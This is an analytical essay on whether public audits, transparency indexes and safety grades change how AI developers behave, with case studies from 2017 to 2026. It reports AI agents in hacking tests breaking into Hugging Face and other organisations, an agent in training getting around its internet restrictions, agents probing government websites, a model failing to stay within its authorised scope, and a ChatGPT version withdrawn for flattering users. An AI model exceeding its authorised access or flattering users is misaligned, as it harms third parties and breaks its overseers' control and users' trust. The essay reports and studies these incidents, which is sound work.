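| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on all faces, August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
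| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The three companies named in the audit improved a lot, and the two it left out did worse than all three. IBM and Microsoft also mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, so it very likely had some influence.

But this was not an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so those two may have improved just as fast from a worse start. The comparison covered only five companies, and the researchers didn't choose them at random. They added Amazon, for instance, after learning that police were using its software. The named companies had also received their own results, so they knew what to fix.

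Private pressure may also have influenced the companies. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies their results in December 2017, seven weeks before *The New York Times* reported them, and told them when the study would come out. IBM released its new version two weeks after the newspaper story, so it must have started work while the results were still private, though it knew they would be published.

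The audit seems to have had less effect on companies it didn't name, although Amazon and Kairos had six months to read about the problem and check their own software, and the head of Kairos wrote publicly about the audit. By contrast, improvements after OSHA's press releases were clearer at neighbouring workplaces than at the named ones. Perhaps employers expected OSHA to inspect them next, while Amazon had no particular reason to expect a second audit.

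The improvement on the task in the headlines also did not extend to face recognition in general. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested 189 face-recognition algorithms, many of them on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Some wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

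IBM responded to the audit in two other ways. It reported an error rate of just 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, because it counted only answers that its program gave a confidence score of at least 99%. It also built a more varied set of training photographs from pictures on Flickr, without the consent of the people in them.

In June 2020, IBM stopped selling face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft at least temporarily stopped selling it to the police. Those were much bigger changes, but they followed nationwide protests against police racism, so the audit was at most one cause among several.

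### Three editions of a transparency score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as whether they report how much computing power a model's training took. When the index began in 2023, Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, said he hoped the comparison would motivate companies to do better, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

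The average score rose sharply in the second edition and fell sharply in the third. The averages for the six companies that appeared in every edition are calculated from their individual scores.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average, all companies | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Average, the six companies in every edition | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Who gathered the information | Researchers | Companies | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 |
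| Questions | Original 100 | Same 100 | Only 9 unchanged |

The rise in 2024 partly reflected new disclosure. The questions stayed the same, but the researchers asked companies to write their own reports instead of searching for public information themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index, together with other interventions, drives such improvements. That seems right for disclosure, since the companies wrote these reports for the index. But a company that answers a questionnaire more fully hasn't necessarily changed how it builds or tests its models.

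The average score fell 17 points in 2025, partly because four of the 13 companies were new to the index and averaged only about 22 points. Among the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, the average fell only about 6 points, from 55 to 49. The questions also became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says the researchers tightened several of them so that vague answers would no longer earn a point.

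But some companies became more secretive. Wan and colleagues looked at the nine unchanged questions and at what companies had said about similar subjects before. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it didn't. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published a detailed one for Llama 2. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six regular companies in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

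Plenty of evidence also suggests that companies write their reports to score well. IBM, which scored a record 95, followed the format of the researchers' sample answers almost everywhere. After the researchers showed companies their provisional results, the companies clarified or added to their answers and gained an average of nearly 10 points. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled. That may be because the companies willing to write one were already more open, or because they could add information that outsiders didn't have.

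Companies that disclose information to raise their score can still reveal something useful. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, some for the first time. The two groups of companies aren't the same, but this is probably the best example of the index getting developers to disclose something that matters for safety.

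The largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all ranked around the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking does little to stop developers from all disclosing less, because a developer that stops disclosing its training methods keeps its place as long as its competitors stop too.

### Grades for safety

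The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which aims at "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". A panel of experts grades each developer on safety as well as openness, covering subjects such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic got a C+ (2.66 out of 4), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). All three scores were close to those from six months earlier, while Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Despite repeated grading, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development in some circumstances, according to the reviewers' findings reported in Axios' *AI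 companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

One of the index's indicators is whether a company has a framework for reporting serious incidents. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal plans for responding to incidents, but such plans don't necessarily include a commitment to disclose them.

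The same indicator lists eight reports that OpenAI had published since February 2024 about criminals, propagandists and others misusing its models. Anthropic had published similar ones. It isn't surprising that developers regularly published reports on customers' misconduct but had no visible framework for reporting escapes by their own agents, since the first kind of report can make a developer look vigilant and the second makes it look careless.

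The grades are based on public documents and companies' survey answers, so they can't reflect failures that a company keeps to itself. The summer 2026 edition came out on 7 July, with OpenAI in second place. OpenAI resumed a hacking test the same day, and four days later the agents in that test broke into Hugging Face.

This makes the safety grades weak evidence on whether publicity changes what developers do. A grade could rise because a developer acted more safely or because its paperwork improved, and it could stay flat despite improvements that the indicators don't measure. The edition published just before the break-ins also can't show how developers reacted to them.

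### What OpenAI and Anthropic did after July 2026

The months after the Hugging Face break-in are a better test, because two developers stopped some of what they had been doing. The table lists what they announced and when each step became public, which was sometimes later than when the company took it. The last column is a judgement.

| Step | Became public | Strongest rival explanation | Evidence that publicity mattered |
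| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model that lacked stronger controls | 7 August | The model might be dangerously good at hacking | Weak |
| OpenAI paused some training of models meant for release for two weeks | 18 August | It needed time to build safeguards | Weak to moderate |
| OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 | 21 August | It expected regulation anyway and could afford the cost | Moderate |
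| Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and some risky training | 31 August | Its models had already breached three organisations | Weak |
| Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it | From 12 September | Both expected regulation, and neither wanted to look worse than the other | Moderate |
| OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models use tools | By 25 September | Another agent had got around its restrictions | Weak to moderate |
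| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | The model had failed internal tests | Weak |

All of these steps became public after Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins, but publicity may not have prompted the steps. The developers also learned from the break-ins that their agents were more dangerous, and worse contained, than they had thought.

OpenAI probably shelved GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because of the danger the model posed. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No outsider had seen it misbehave, so OpenAI wasn't responding to complaints about that model. But it may have judged the results more strictly than it would have in a year with less publicity, when fewer people would have blamed it for another escape.

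The pause in August was limited. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, while research and customers' products carried on. The safeguards still seem to have been expensive. OpenAI said they caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A company that only wanted better headlines would probably have chosen something cheaper, though the public has only OpenAI's word for the cost.

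It is unclear when Anthropic's halt began. Anthropic announced it a month after admitting to its own break-ins, but said the pause in risky training had lasted several weeks, so it could have started close to the admission. Misconfigured evaluations had caused the break-ins, which gave Anthropic an obvious reason to stop similar evaluations even if nobody else had found out.

### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

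OpenAI's request to California is easier to link to publicity, because it was a public statement about a public event. The company asked for a requirement to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other companies' systems and access confidential information. Such attempts would closely resemble the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until after Governor Newsom signed it.

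OpenAI's position had already begun to change, though. After the signing, it backed the laws in New York and Illinois, according to The Next Web. It also hoped similar state laws would eventually become a national standard. A company that expects regulation can gain by helping to write it, and OpenAI's head of global affairs predicted a national law in early 2027.

Large developers can also afford compliance more easily than their smaller competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI, but added that the protections might be needed anyway. A year earlier, OpenAI had itself warned Newsom about the burden on young firms.

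The Next Web also reports a more cynical reading by the journalist Pranav Dixit, which is that OpenAI could advertise its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

OpenAI could have shown it meant the request by starting to monitor its models in this way whether or not California required it. When The Next Web wrote about the request, OpenAI hadn't said whether it would do so. California's legislature was also in the last days of its session, so OpenAI could ask for a stricter law with little risk of getting one soon.

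The promise of embedded evaluators has a similar weakness. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made it in an essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then said his company would match it. Amodei's public promise seems to have prompted Altman's, which suggests that public comparison matters to their companies. But a promise is weaker evidence than a pause, because the companies still have to decide which rooms the evaluators can enter and which records they can see.

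Pressure from staff may have played a part too. In July, 1,134 people in the AI industry asked the US government for a way to slow the race between developers. One of them, a Google DeepMind employee, called the break-ins a wake-up call but doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. Staff pressure and publicity aren't always separate explanations, because publicity can lead staff to put pressure on their employers, as it seems to have done at workplaces near those OSHA named.

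### What they did before anyone was watching

If developers respond only to publicity, they should do little about problems that nobody outside knows about. Their record before July 2026 is mixed.

OpenAI let its testing continue after the warning signs of May and June, and resumed it two days after discovering the more serious compromise of 5 July. A month later, under scrutiny from the whole industry, it paused some training for two weeks. Publicity may explain the change, but OpenAI had also learned in the meantime that its agents had attacked another company. The two explanations are hard to separate because only a day passed between OpenAI learning this and the public learning it.

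OpenAI also withdrew a version of ChatGPT in April 2025, within days of releasing it, because it flattered users too much. Some testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Users then complained publicly. This is a small case, but it allows a closer comparison than most between a private warning and a public one about the same fault. The people affected were customers, who could easily have left.

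Other steps came before any scandal. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations in early April 2026 because the model could find security flaws that criminals might exploit. The July break-ins can't explain that decision. Anthropic may have feared future bad publicity, or liked the prestige of a restricted product, but the danger was real and was reason enough.

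The September pause may show both influences. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped that training run. The much wider pause came with a public report a few days later. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Perhaps OpenAI would have stopped the single run in any year, but paused the rest because it could no longer risk another public failure. This is a guess, but it fits the earlier events fairly well.

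### Did publicity make developers more guarded?

There are some signs that publicity has changed what AI developers do. The number of companies willing to write a report for the transparency index fell from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025. Microsoft wrote one in 2024 but declined in 2025. Companies gave various reasons for declining, and one said its team was too busy. Among the large developers that the researchers scored, Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions with the same statement that the information was proprietary.

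Low grades don't seem to persuade companies to answer the graders' questions either. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. Mistral came last and said the institute's framework didn't suit its way of developing models. But it was being graded for the first time, so an earlier bad grade can't explain why it didn't answer.

Something other than publicity may explain why developers have become more secretive. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which give developers a reason to hide their training data, and to competition over computing power. Both pressures grew over the same period as the scorecards.

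OpenAI may have become quicker to disclose new incidents after the July break-ins. It reported the escape of 20 September within five days, whereas the message boards from its training runs had taken 85 days to become public. But the public didn't hear about the agents' summer visits to government websites until late September. OpenAI may have reported the escape faster only because it was easier to explain.

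Some companies believe that openness attracts customers. The three highest scorers in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and IBM advertises its models to businesses as trustworthy. A bank building a product on a model has more use for details about the model's training data than someone asking a chatbot for a recipe. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also class as selling to businesses, scored only 39.

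There is also no visible sign that Anthropic lost much business because of the break-ins. Its revenue grew by nearly half in the quarter it disclosed them, and its record share sale followed in November. Revenue might have grown faster without the bad news, but these figures give rival developers little reason to fear losing customers over a similar disclosure.
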